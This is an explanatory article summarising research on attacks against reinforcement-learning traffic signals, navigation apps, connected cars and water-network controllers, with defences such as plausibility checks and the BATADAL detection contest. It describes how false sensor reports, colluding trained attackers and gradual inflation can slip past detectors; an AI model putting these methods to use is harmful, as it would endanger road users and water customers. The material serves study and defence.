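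False reports are much better suited to disrupting traffic than to saving the attacker time. With ten invented vehicles per lane, a vehicle on the attacker's approach saved half a second on average, while one on another approach lost 11.6 seconds. Few drivers would send false reports to save half a second, though they might gain more at a junction where they normally wait longer.

### Knowing the controller adds almost nothing

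Saleh and colleagues compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

| Attacker | Average wait, ten per lane | Average wait, twenty per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Invents a random number of vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Imitates the signal, sees one approach | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Imitates the signal, sees all approaches | 16.7 s | 26.7 s |
| Always invents as many vehicles as allowed | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |

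An attacker who always reported the longest queue allowed did at least as much damage as one who had trained an imitation of the signal. An imitation that saw only one approach predicted the signal's choice 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one that saw everything, but the lower accuracy made little difference to the delay.

Knowing the signal's exact policy did not help much either. In a separate comparison with ten invented vehicles per lane, a white-box attacker, who knew the policy, raised the wait to 17.0 seconds, and one who used an imitation of it raised it to 16.4. The white-box attacker raised the wait to 56.4 seconds only when allowed to raise or lower any of the signal's inputs, which no roadside attacker could do by inventing vehicles.

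An attacker who can only make a queue look longer doesn't need to know the signal's policy to work out which way to lie. Keeping the policy secret would therefore do little to protect this signal. Limiting which inputs an outsider can change, and by how much, would be more useful.

The best attack depends on whose waiting time the attacker cares about. A selfish attacker might prefer random inflation, even though it looks weak in the table. It cut the average wait on the attacker's approach to 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.7 for the imitation attack and 2.1 for reporting the longest possible queue, and it delayed the other approaches less.

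### When an attack cancels the benefit

The attack increased the average wait at the learning signal fivefold, to 27.2 seconds, but the average at the fixed-time signal was longer, at 38.9 seconds. The fivefold increase therefore sounds much worse than it is if the alternative was the fixed-time signal. An operator who suspected an attack and switched this junction to its fixed timetable would have made the average wait longer, though a better timetable or a more damaging attack could change that.

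An older connected signal was far less tolerant of error. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and tested at real junctions in Arizona and California. I-SIG estimates when each vehicle will arrive, then calculates the signal plan with the smallest total delay, without any learning.

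In simulation, false data from a single vehicle raised I-SIG's total delay by as much as 68.1%. I-SIG normally cuts delay by 26.6%, so if drivers lost 100 hours under the previous system, they would lose 73.4 hours with I-SIG and up to 123.4 with I-SIG under attack. A 36% increase in I-SIG's delay is enough to cancel its benefit. At the Cologne junction, an attack would have to make the average wait more than seven times as long to cancel the benefit.

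One vehicle could do so much damage because of a shortcut in I-SIG's planning. The roadside computer was too slow to plan far ahead, so the system tried to get every expected vehicle through on its lane's next green light. A single vehicle that claimed it would arrive late could hold up everyone else. Chen and colleagues found that planning further ahead largely solved this problem if nearly every vehicle had a radio.

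When many vehicles had no radio, I-SIG had to estimate where they were, and one false report could make it infer a whole queue. Attacks on this estimate raised total delay by up to 193.3% in simulations of a real junction with measured traffic. Left-turn queues grew until they blocked the lanes going straight on. During the jam in one simulation, about 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. This is closer to gridlock than the delay in Cologne, but it involved only one junction.

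I-SIG shows that a traffic signal that does not learn can still be vulnerable to false reports. The harm depends on how much weight the controller gives each report and on whether the resulting queue has room to grow.

### Drivers who collude

A group of drivers might lie to a whole network of signals to shorten their own trips. *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) simulates this on a road network based on Monaco's, with 30 learning signals that communicate with their neighbours. Of the 493 vehicles, 30 collude, and each of these can pretend to be up to ten vehicles.

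The colluding vehicles were a multi-agent system too. Each learned how many vehicles to claim to be, based on the time, its location and the traffic ahead, and exchanged information with other colluders nearby. Their shared reward was

r = −(1/n) Σ (wᵢ,now − wᵢ,before)

where n is the number of colluders on the road and wᵢ is the total time that colluder i has spent waiting. The formula leaves out everyone else. The results, averaged over five groups of colluders, were:

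| What the colluders report | Colluders' average wait | Other vehicles' average wait |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle each (the truth) | 15.3 s | 25.3 s |
| Five vehicles each | 4.6 s | 34.5 s |
| Ten vehicles each | 2.0 s | 37.6 s |
| A number chosen by the learned policy | 1.2 s | 40.9 s |

Colluders who used the learned policy also finished their trips about 14 seconds sooner, while other vehicles took about 16 seconds longer. As in Cologne, a simple exaggeration worked almost as well as a trained attack. Colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles saved 94% as much waiting time as those who used the learned policy.

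The harm to other vehicles was a side effect and varied a lot. The learned policy made them wait longer in four of the five groups, but in the fifth their average wait fell from 25.3 to 22.0 seconds. The colluders in that group still got what they wanted, though an attacker trying to cause disruption would have counted the result as a failure.

Qu and colleagues also found that each colluder gained less as the group grew. They tested this with one random selection of vehicles, adding five at a time:

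| Colluders | Average wait if honest | Average wait when colluding | Trip time saved per colluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 s | 1.0 s | 19.0 s |
| 10 | 18.8 s | 0.2 s | 18.5 s |
| 15 | 18.3 s | 1.0 s | 17.4 s |
| 20 | 14.2 s | 1.1 s | 13.1 s |
| 25 | 15.2 s | 1.9 s | 13.2 s |
| 30 | 14.8 s | 0.9 s | 13.9 s |

These figures are weak evidence that the colluders got in each other's way, though that would be plausible, since two of them may want different phases at the same junction. Their wait stayed below two seconds at every group size, and the saving shrank mainly because the vehicles added later had less waiting to avoid. Thirty vehicles were only about 6% of the traffic. Competition would surely matter in a much larger group, because a signal can't give everyone priority.

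### Attacks on several junctions

An attacker can spread invented vehicles over several junctions so that no single queue looks suspicious. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (Al Mallah, Halabi and Farooq, 2020) studies such an attack using traffic data from Montréal. The attacker places fake vehicles where they seem likely to affect the network most, but keeps the number in each lane within the lane's capacity.

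More recent attacks try to do more damage with less interference. *Stealthy Black-Box Attack With Dynamic Threshold Against MARL-Based Traffic Signal Control System* (2024) attacks a network of learning signals only at moments it identifies as critical. In simulation, this significantly reduced the network's performance. When Saleh and colleagues tried a similar rule at their junction, it acted in only 4% of decisions and caused no delay. They had not tuned the rule for that signal, so their result is not a fair test of the original attack.

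Several vehicles can also coordinate their reports. In *Collaborative Attack Sequence Generation Model Based on Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), coordinated attackers caused 15% more delay than a single vehicle. Their attack ratio was also 40% lower, which the paper treats as a sign of stealth.

Attackers may not need many false identities in newer systems that use cooperative perception. In these systems, a connected vehicle reports its own position and the other vehicles its sensors detect, so one false identity can add many vehicles. Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, trained an attacker to invent one connected vehicle and the vehicles it supposedly detected. This raised the average delay at a learning traffic signal by 62.5%.

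In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) simulated four learning signals in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using traffic patterns that the county supplied. They added errors to the vehicle counts at all four junctions. Outside rush hour, the signals performed worse as the attack grew stronger. In rush hour, the signals did better than fixed-time signals until the attack began, although the network was unstable even without the attack. An attack on a road network already near capacity could have much larger effects than the same attack on a quiet one.

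These studies measure delay, lost reward or the number of stopped vehicles. Gridlock requires queues from one junction to block the next, and none of these measures alone shows that this has happened. An attacker might also try to cause gridlock without targeting the signals, through false route guidance or stalled vehicles.

### Checking whether a report is plausible

Saleh and colleagues suggest two simple checks: whether reports from different approaches are consistent, and whether a queue has grown faster than is physically possible. If at most one vehicle can join a lane every two seconds, a queue can't grow by more than five vehicles in ten seconds. A sudden jump of twenty would fail the second check, but an attacker could add five vehicles every ten seconds and reach twenty in forty seconds. They have not tested either check, and they say any test should include an attacker who adapts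 to the defence.

Chen and colleagues argued that a check based only on what vehicles report is unlikely to work, because an attacker can make a false journey look normal. The signal needs at least one source of data the attacker doesn't control, such as a camera or a detector in the road.

Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, built and tested such a check for I-SIG. It compares reports with what a roadside camera sees. Beyond the camera's range, it estimates where a vehicle should be from the one in front, using a standard model in which drivers keep a distance of

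s = vτ + d

where v is the speed, τ the driver's reaction time and d the gap when stopped. At 15 metres per second, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a stopping gap of 8 metres, the next vehicle should be about 30.5 metres behind. The further a reported position is from the expected one, the more suspicious it is.

Honest drivers sometimes behave unusually too, for instance when they change lanes. The check therefore recalculates the signal plan without each of the five most suspicious vehicles in turn. If leaving a vehicle out reduces the estimated total delay by more than a set percentage, the system treats that vehicle as an attacker.

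Shen and colleagues tested this check in simulation against Chen and colleagues' attacks. When every vehicle had a radio, it caught every attack without a false alarm. When only a quarter did, it caught 95.4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 7%, or 69.6% at a rate of 1%. The system decides roughly every 30 to 60 seconds, so a 7% rate means a false alarm about every 7 to 14 minutes. That might be acceptable if each false alarm made the signal ignore one vehicle for one decision, but it would be far too frequent if each one revoked a driver's certificate. Shen and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several decisions to reduce false alarms.

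The test did not include a learning signal. Comparing reports with camera images should work for any controller, but the second step relies on I-SIG's calculation of total delay. The Cologne signal picks a phase without that calculation, so its designers would need another way to measure how much each vehicle affects the decision. The attackers in the test also had only one identity each and did not try to evade the check.

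Other defences limit the damage without identifying who sent the false reports. Al Mallah and colleagues treat the attack as a game in which the attacker chooses where to put fake vehicles and the signals set how much weight to give the data from each junction. The signals use the weights that do best against the worst attack. In their simulations, this cut lost time at the attacked junctions by about 48.9%. Stern and Kiani found that combining the signals' rewards locally left fewer vehicles stopped under attack than combining them across the whole network.

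Qu and colleagues recommend stricter control of certificates, so that one vehicle can't easily pose as ten. They also suggest updating the signals' policies often, since their colluders needed many rounds of practice to learn the old one. Their results give little reason to expect much from frequent updates, because colluders who always claimed to be ten vehicles did nearly as well with no practice.

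Independent sensors seem the most promising defence against false vehicle reports, but a city would have to install some of the equipment that the reports were supposed to replace. The signals in the Cologne study, for example, rely on vehicle reports because they lack sensors of their own. The city would also have to protect the new sensors, since the attack that Stern and Kiani simulated falsifies data from roadside detectors.

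## Gridlock across a city

A false report to one traffic signal mostly delays the drivers at that junction. An attacker who wants to jam a whole city might misdirect drivers or stop their cars. Researchers have simulated both. Many driverless cars have also stopped at once in real cities, though the causes reported so far are faults rather than attacks.

### How a queue becomes gridlock

A queue takes up road space. Suppose a one-lane street is 150 metres long and each waiting car needs 7.5 metres, so the street holds 20 cars. If 15 cars join the queue each minute and only 10 leave, the queue grows by five cars a minute and fills the street in four minutes. The next car has no room to enter and may stop in the junction behind.

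Until then, only people using that street were losing time. Now the stopped car also blocks the crossing road, even if that road is empty beyond the junction. A queue forms on the crossing road and grows back towards the next junction, where the same thing can happen.

Gridlock sets in when the chain of queues closes into a loop. For example, four one-way streets around a city block may be full, with the first car in each waiting to turn into the next. The cars on each street can't move until those on the next street do, so none can move. They stay stuck even if no more traffic arrives, like the two warehouse robots that met nose to nose in the aisle. An ordinary queue clears once fewer cars arrive than leave, but a closed loop clears only if a driver backs out or finds another exit.

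### False travel times in Sioux Falls

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Eghtesad, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates an attacker who feeds false travel times to drivers' navigation apps. The simulation uses a standard test model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 one-way road links. Each pair of junctions has 100 to 500 vehicles travelling between them. At every junction, drivers choose the route that looks fastest from there.

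The attacker doesn't touch the cars or the signals. For each road, drivers see the time

ŵ = w + a

where w is the real travel time and a is the delay that the attacker has invented. The attack budget B limits the sum of the invented delays across all roads at each step. The attacker knows the whole road network, every trip and the position of every vehicle.

The attacker's objective is to

maximise N₀ + γN₁ + γ²N₂ and so on

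where Nₜ is the number of vehicles that have not yet arrived at step t, and γ is the discount factor. If γ were 1, this sum would be the total time that all vehicles spend on the road. For example, if three cars take 2, 3 and 5 steps to arrive, the numbers still travelling are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, the same as 2 + 3 + 5.

A single learner has difficulty choosing 76 false delays at every step, and it would have to choose far more in a model of Chicago, which has 2,950 road links. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore divided Sioux Falls into four areas and trained one attack agent for each, rewarding it for the number of vehicles in its area. A fifth agent divides the budget among the four so that they don't compete for it, and its reward is the number of vehicles still travelling anywhere in the city.

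The study compared this team with several simpler strategies. A greedy attacker spreads the budget in proportion to how many drivers plan to use each road. If 300 drivers plan to use one road and 100 another, a budget of 10 adds 7.5 to the first road's travel time and 2.5 to the second's. Other strategies applied the greedy rule within each area, used one learner for the whole city, or trained only part of the team.

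The trained team could raise total travel time by 50%. Eghtesad and colleagues also report that the team performed 10% to 50% better, depending on the budget, but they do not specify which strategy they compared it with. With the smallest budget, the greedy attacks reduced total travel time because they drove people away from crowded roads and spread the traffic more evenly. When drivers each choose their own fastest route, the result is not necessarily the best traffic flow for everyone, so a badly chosen lie can improve it.

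### Delay without a standstill

The simulation calculates the travel time on each road as

w = t(1 + b(n/c)^p)

where t is the time on an empty road, n the number of vehicles on it, c its capacity, and b and p set how quickly traffic slows it down. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, trace this formula to a 1964 manual from the US Bureau of Public Roads. With t = 10 minutes, b = 0.15 and p = 4, it gives:

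| Traffic as a share of capacity | Travel time |
|---|---|
| Empty road | 10 minutes |
| At capacity | 11.5 minutes |
| One and a half times capacity | 17.6 minutes |
| Twice capacity | 34 minutes |
| Three times capacity | 131.5 minutes |

A false delay can do a lot of harm because the curve is steep. Suppose two such roads, A and B, lead to the same place, and each has a capacity of 1,000 cars and carries 1,000. Every trip takes 11.5 minutes. An attacker then adds 7.5 minutes to the time that drivers see for road A. Drivers switch to road B until the two roads look equally slow, leaving 500 cars on A and 1,500 on B. The actual trip now takes 10.1 minutes on A and 17.6 on B, so total travel time rises by about 37%.

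But the formula gives a finite travel time however many cars are on a road, so every car eventually reaches the end. In the Sioux Falls simulation, the car then enters its next road even if there is no room for it. Queues therefore can't grow back through a junction, and the 50% increase measures delay, not gridlock. In a real city, the same false information might do more damage if streets filled up, or less because some drivers would ignore the app or see the queue for themselves.

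### Catching the attacker in time

The 2026 paper adds a detector for false travel times. At each step, the detector receives the same times as the drivers, along with a short history, and can raise an alarm. A correct alarm stops all further tampering, while a false alarm carries a penalty. The attacker has no fixed budget in this version, but larger changes to the travel times are more likely to trigger an alarm.

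The researchers trained attackers and detectors in turn, each against the best mix of strategies the other side had found so far. In Sioux Falls, the resulting attack was 22% more effective than the best simpler attack, and the detector did 14% better than the best alternative defence. Even with that detector, the strongest attack raised total travel time by 38%.

Detection is difficult because the false information soon causes real congestion. In the two-road example, the attacker lies only about road A, but the jam on road B is real. Accidents and large events also produce unusual travel times, so a detector that treated every unusual time as an attack would raise many false alarms. After a correct alarm, a real navigation service could ignore untrusted reports and use past averages or its own sensors. That would stop new drivers from following the false information, but the cars already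 on road B would take time to clear.

### Which roads to target, and who would listen

An attacker who can lie about only a few roads has to choose them carefully. There are about 75 million ways to pick five roads out of 100, and the worst combination may not include the roads that would cause the most congestion on their own. *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Road Networks with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pung, 2022) trained an agent to choose between two and five roads in a model of Davis, California. False delays on the chosen roads made vehicles avoid them. The agent's choices caused significantly more congestion than picking the busiest roads or the roads that appear in the largest number of shortest routes. All the vehicles in this model drive themselves and rely completely on the central controller's travel times.

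Human drivers may be less likely to follow false directions. In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to follow such directions. Of 3,301 people who saw a text message about an accident, 89% gave a score of at least 6. The share was 97% among 1,000 people who saw a picture of a road-closure sign, and 50% among another 1,000 who saw a message advertising a big sale at a shop. These are stated intentions, and a driver who is late for work and doesn't know the sender might well ignore the message.

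Waniek and colleagues therefore simulated several rates of compliance, using a model of Chicago with more than five million trips a day. The attacker told drivers to avoid ten stretches of road, chosen because many shortest routes passed along them. About 1,100 trips took at least an hour longer when 25% of drivers complied, and about 29,300 did when 75% complied. The larger number is still less than 0.6% of all trips.

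At 50% compliance, the attack made 9.3% of drivers arrive later, but 7.3% arrived earlier. When the attacker chose the roads at random, the two groups were almost equal, at about 5.5% each. Concentrating the targets in the business district affected traffic up to two kilometres away.

The false sale instead drew drivers towards one place. With 10% compliance, about 20,000 vehicles changed their plans, and traffic became much heavier around the shop. Most trips that stayed more than a kilometre from it had almost no delay, so this attack may suit someone who wants to disrupt a particular neighbourhood rather than the whole city.

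Cars in the Chicago model do take up space, and they must wait to enter a full street. But while a car waits at the end of its street for room on the next one, the simulation removes it from the street. Waiting cars therefore can't block the junction behind them, so this model can't produce the closed loop of queues either.

### Enough disabled cars to cut up Manhattan

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who disables many connected cars at once, wherever they happen to be. This can stop traffic completely if the disabled cars line up across every lane of a road.

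They estimated the chance of this from geometry alone. Two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes block both lanes if their centres are less than s = 14 metres apart, because another car then can't steer between them. On a road of length L, a randomly placed pair is that close with probability

q = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

With ℓ lanes and n disabled cars in each lane, the chance that the road is blocked is

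P = 1 − (1 − q^(ℓ−1))^(n^ℓ)

On a one-kilometre road, the chance q that two disabled cars in different lanes line up is 2.8%. Two lanes with six disabled cars each give 36 possible pairs and a 64% chance of a blockage. A third lane with six more disabled cars lowers that chance to about 15%, because three cars now have to line up.

Vivek and colleagues applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan, randomly marking each road open or blocked according to its probability. Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, nearly every hospital and fire station could be reached from anywhere. At about 13, the street network broke into separate parts of similar size, and above 20 almost every road was blocked.

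Thirteen disabled cars per kilometre is about 10% of the cars that Manhattan's streets can hold, or about 30% of the cars on them in medium traffic. In rush hour, a smaller share is enough to split the city. The four largest car makers each account for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. An attacker who disabled all the cars from one of these makers in rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of splitting the city. With two makers, the chance would be more than 95%.

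A smaller attack can still do serious damage in one place. In one simulated case, 2,500 disabled cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park, while the city as a whole stayed well connected. Disabled cars that leave a lane open still slow traffic, and queues can build up behind them.

The Manhattan calculation has the opposite weakness to the travel-time formula. It can show that a road is blocked but not for how long, because it covers only the immediate aftermath. It leaves out tow trucks, drivers who push a car to the kerb, and police who send traffic over a pavement. It also assumes that an attacker can disable thousands of cars at once. Vivek and colleagues suggest making this harder by dividing connected cars among separate communication networks. With 20 networks of equal size, breaking into one would disable only 5% of connected cars, and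 the chance of splitting the city would be below 10%.

### What happened on real streets

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart of 99 smartphones running Google Maps along a street. Eghtesad and colleagues, citing a press report, write that the app marked the street as heavily congested and suggested other routes. There was no real jam, so this deliberate deception shows that false travel times can reach a real navigation service. Neither Eghtesad and colleagues nor Waniek and colleagues, who also describe the trick, say how many drivers changed route or whether traffic elsewhere got worse.

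In 2022, false orders reportedly drew Yandex taxis to one place in Moscow, which would be closer to a real attack on traffic. Such an attacker does not need to control the cars, because the drivers go where the orders send them. How long the jam lasted and what ended it remain unverified.

The driverless-car stoppages are better documented. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) includes an explanation from Waymo, which runs the city's largest driverless taxi service. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that staff fell behind and cars waited in the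 road for answers.

Waymo's robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, according to GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and six others blocked a single junction. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that during the San Francisco outage, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire.

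In a statement quoted in Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, Waymo blamed the power cut for "gridlock across San Francisco". The failed signals would have delayed traffic even without driverless cars, so it is hard to say how much of the congestion Waymo caused.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. Some were in the middle lanes of an elevated ring road, and passengers were afraid to get out. Police blamed a "system malfunction" but gave no details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). A Chinese technology report, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers and followed a rule to stop where they were. It also reports several rear-end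 collisions, though police said nobody was hurt.

In San Francisco on 4 July 2026, by contrast, the traffic jam came first. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that they blocked the road for hours.

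| Event | Attack or fault | What ended it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weckert's phones, 2020 | Deliberate deception | No real jam to clear | No duration in either study |
| Taxi orders in Moscow, 2022 | Reported attack | Not verified | Not verified |
| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Fault after a power cut | Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., and people moved about 60 cars by hand | Hours; Waymo said it had cleared the reported blockages before 7 p.m., and service resumed the next day |
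| Wuhan, March 2026 | Fault, according to police | Some passengers walked away, and police rescued others | Nearly two hours for one passenger; the service was still suspended in July |
| San Francisco fireworks, July 2026 | Heavy traffic, then flat batteries | Tow trucks removed some of the cars | Hours |

None of the driverless-car stoppages came close to splitting a city in the way Vivek and colleagues describe. Their threshold is 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, which 100 cars would reach over less than eight kilometres of a single lane. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless taxis in Wuhan, so about a tenth of the fleet stopped. But a few cars in the wrong place can delay an ambulance, and that delay would barely change an average over all the city's traffic.

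The faults in December and March also show how cars in a fleet can fail at the same time. In San Francisco, the cars relied on the same remote staff, and in Wuhan, if the Chinese report is right, on the same connection to central computers. An attacker who interrupted such a service might cause a similar stoppage, though neither fault shows how hard that would be. Separate networks would limit how many cars a lost connection could stop, but would have helped less in San Francisco, where one blackout affected cars across much of the city. A draft Chinese safety standard from June 2026 would require driverless cars to rely on their onboard systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

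## Simulated attacks on a water network

A town stores water in tanks, so taps can keep running for hours after its pumps stop, whereas a traffic jam delays drivers immediately. The harm from an attack on a water network therefore depends on how much water the tanks hold and how soon somebody notices. Researchers have simulated attacks that overflow tanks, hide leaks and drain a town's reserves. These attacks targeted fixed control rules, a leak detector and garden sprinklers rather than teams of pumps controlled by learning agents, which are still experimental.

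### What a water controller decides

Water enters a network from a source such as a reservoir, a well or a treatment plant. Pumps push it through the pipes, and valves control where it goes and how fast. Tanks store some of it, often on high ground so that gravity keeps up the pressure when the pumps slow down or stop. Sensors measure the pressure in the pipes and the level in the tanks.

Controllers are small computers that set which pumps run, how fast they run and how far each valve opens. They are part of the utility's operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment. *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated town called C-Town, whose water network is modelled on a real medium-sized one. C-Town has nine controllers and a central computer that coordinates them. One controller starts a pump when the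 water in a tank falls below 4 metres, and a second pump when it falls below 1 metre. This controller has no sensor in the tank, so it relies on readings from another controller.

C-Town's controllers are a multi-agent system even though they do not learn. Each acts on the readings it receives and changes the flow and pressure under which the others operate.

Simple rules like these can waste energy. Pumps typically hold a pressure high enough to meet any demand, even when a lower pressure would suffice (Sammet, 2025, *Decentralized Operation of Urban Water Distribution Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

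### Pumps that learn

Hajgató, Paál and Gyires-Tóth (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems*, trained a single agent to set pump speeds in a simulated network. At each step, the agent makes one pump speed slightly higher or lower, or leaves everything as it is. The value of a setting is

v = (8/16)s + (5/16)e + (3/16)f

where s is the share of junctions with acceptable pressure, e is the pumps' efficiency relative to the best they could achieve, and f is the town's consumption divided by the sum of that consumption and the flow into and out of the tanks. Suppose 380 of 400 junctions have acceptable pressure, the pumps reach 80% of their best efficiency, and the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour while 25 flow into or out of the tanks. Then v is 0.475 + 0.25 + 0.15, or 0.875.

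If 40 more junctions lost pressure, v would fall by only 0.05, even if one of them served a hospital.

The agent earned rewards for approaching the settings that a conventional search method had found, and for stopping at a setting almost as good. It reached about 99% of the conventional solution's value on a network of 22 nodes, and about 98% on a network of 399 nodes. In the larger network it needed about 20 steps, while the conventional method needed about 70 simulations. Once trained, the agent needs only pressure readings. Someone who falsified those readings might mislead it, as false vehicle reports mislead a traffic signal, but Hajgató and colleagues did not test this.

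Their agent also considers only the present and is penalized for using the tanks, so it can't learn to fill them at night for the morning. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for learning agents, includes a town network whose pump controller must meet demand over time without letting tanks overflow.

Other researchers have divided the work among several agents. Hu, Gao and Zhong (2023) proposed this in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for real-time scheduling of pump and valve* as a way to cope with uncertain demand. Sammet trained agents to operate pumps, valves and a tank in simulated city networks. In one task, the agents had to store water at night for the next day's peak demand. Agents trained with shared information learned to coordinate the pumps and the tank, but agents that learned independently did not do so reliably.

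*Energy-saving scheduling for multiple water intake pumping stations in water treatment plants* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used records from three pumping stations in Suzhou, China. Each station had its own agent, which could change the station's water intake once an hour. The agents used 10.0% less energy than manual scheduling, though about 95% of that saving came from one station. The researchers tested the agents on models built from past data rather than on the real pumps, and they left out pump failures. In these models, each station's water level and pressure depended only on its own operation, so one agent's mistakes could not physically affect the other stations.

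In *WaterAdmin* (2026), AI agents manage a simulated network of 97 nodes but leave the pumps beside the tanks to fixed rules. Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that agents that learn without a central controller could suit water networks and other infrastructure. They also point out that messages between agents may be slow or unreliable, and that it is hard to tell which agent caused a result. For example, if pressure drops at the edge of town, the cause could be the agent at one pump or its neighbour.

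There seems to be no public record of a utility that runs its pumps with several learning agents. But RLCore, a company founded in 2024, said in June 2026 that municipal, wastewater and industrial facilities were using its learning software on top of their existing control systems. It did not say that the software consists of several agents. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* lists chemical dosing, pumping and aeration as the most promising uses.

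Researchers at the software company Autodesk trained one agent on a model of part of the English utility Anglian Water's network. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Revolutionizing Water Management* that the agent would have saved about 4.5% in 2020. Its suggestions supplement those of an older method, and the software recommends whichever schedule looks best.

### From stopped pumps to dry taps

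An attacker might have any of several goals, and they differ in how quickly they harm people:

| Goal | What happens if it succeeds | What can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Empty a tank | Homes lose water when the tank runs out | Staff restart the pumps in time |
| Lower the pressure | Taps run weakly, and fire crews may lack water | Other pumps and tanks serve the same area |
| Waste water or energy | Costs rise and reserves shrink | The source has plenty of water |
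| Spoil the quality | People may drink unsafe water | Tests detect the problem before the water reaches them |
| Hide a leak | The utility keeps losing water | Somebody sees the leak or notices the extra flow |

For the first goal, the size of the tank largely determines how much time the utility has. Suppose a full tank holds 500 cubic metres and the homes it serves use 100 cubic metres an hour. If an attack stops the pumps, the tank lasts five hours. The time without water is

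max(0, T − V/q)

where T is the time until the pumps run again, V the volume in the tank and q the hourly use. If staff find the fault and restart the pumps within two hours, nobody goes without water, and the tank still holds 300 cubic metres. If it takes them eight hours, the homes have no water for three. A tank that was only half full would run dry after two and a half hours, so the same eight-hour fault would leave them without water for five and a half.

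Storage doesn't help in the same way against unsafe water. If the tank fills with it before anyone notices, operators still have to drain or treat up to 500 cubic metres after fixing the controller.

### A contest to detect attacks

In 2017, seven teams competed to detect attacks on the C-Town water network in BATADAL, the Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms. The network has 388 pipe junctions, seven tanks, 11 pumps and one reservoir. The organisers gave the teams hourly readings of 43 quantities, such as tank levels and flows, from a simulated year without attacks and a shorter period with seven attacks. The teams then had to find seven new attacks, which lasted 407 hours in total.

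In one of the practice attacks, a false low reading from a tank kept two pumps running for 60 hours. The tank overflowed, while other false readings hid the rising level from the operators. The attacker used observation perturbation to bring about a chosen state, an overflowing tank.

Taormina and colleagues scored each team by

S = ½[1 − average(d/L)] + ½[(p + n)/2]

where d is the time taken to detect an attack, L the length of that attack, p the share of hours under attack that the team identified, and n the share of safe hours that it classed as safe. An algorithm that never raised an alarm would score 0.25, and one that always did would score 0.75. The organisers deliberately favoured detection because they considered a missed attack more costly than a false alarm.

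The winners, who scored 0.970, used a hydraulic model to simulate what C-Town's readings should be and looked for differences from the actual readings. Three teams that relied on patterns in the data scored between 0.896 and 0.949, and two others scored 0.802 and 0.773. The last team found only three of the seven attacks and scored 0.534, lower than an algorithm that raised the alarm every hour.

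The winners had advantages that a real utility might lack, because the organisers had given every team the network model that generated the readings, and C-Town's water use was fairly regular. A real utility may not know exactly how rough its pipes are or which valves are open, and its customers' water use is less predictable.

The score also measures delay relative to the length of the attack, which is a poor guide to harm. A team that detects a 60-hour attack after six hours gets 0.9 out of 1 for speed. If the attack had stopped the pumps that feed the 500-cubic-metre tank, the homes would already have been without water for an hour. Detecting a two-hour attack after one hour gets only 0.5, although the tank would still be four-fifths full.

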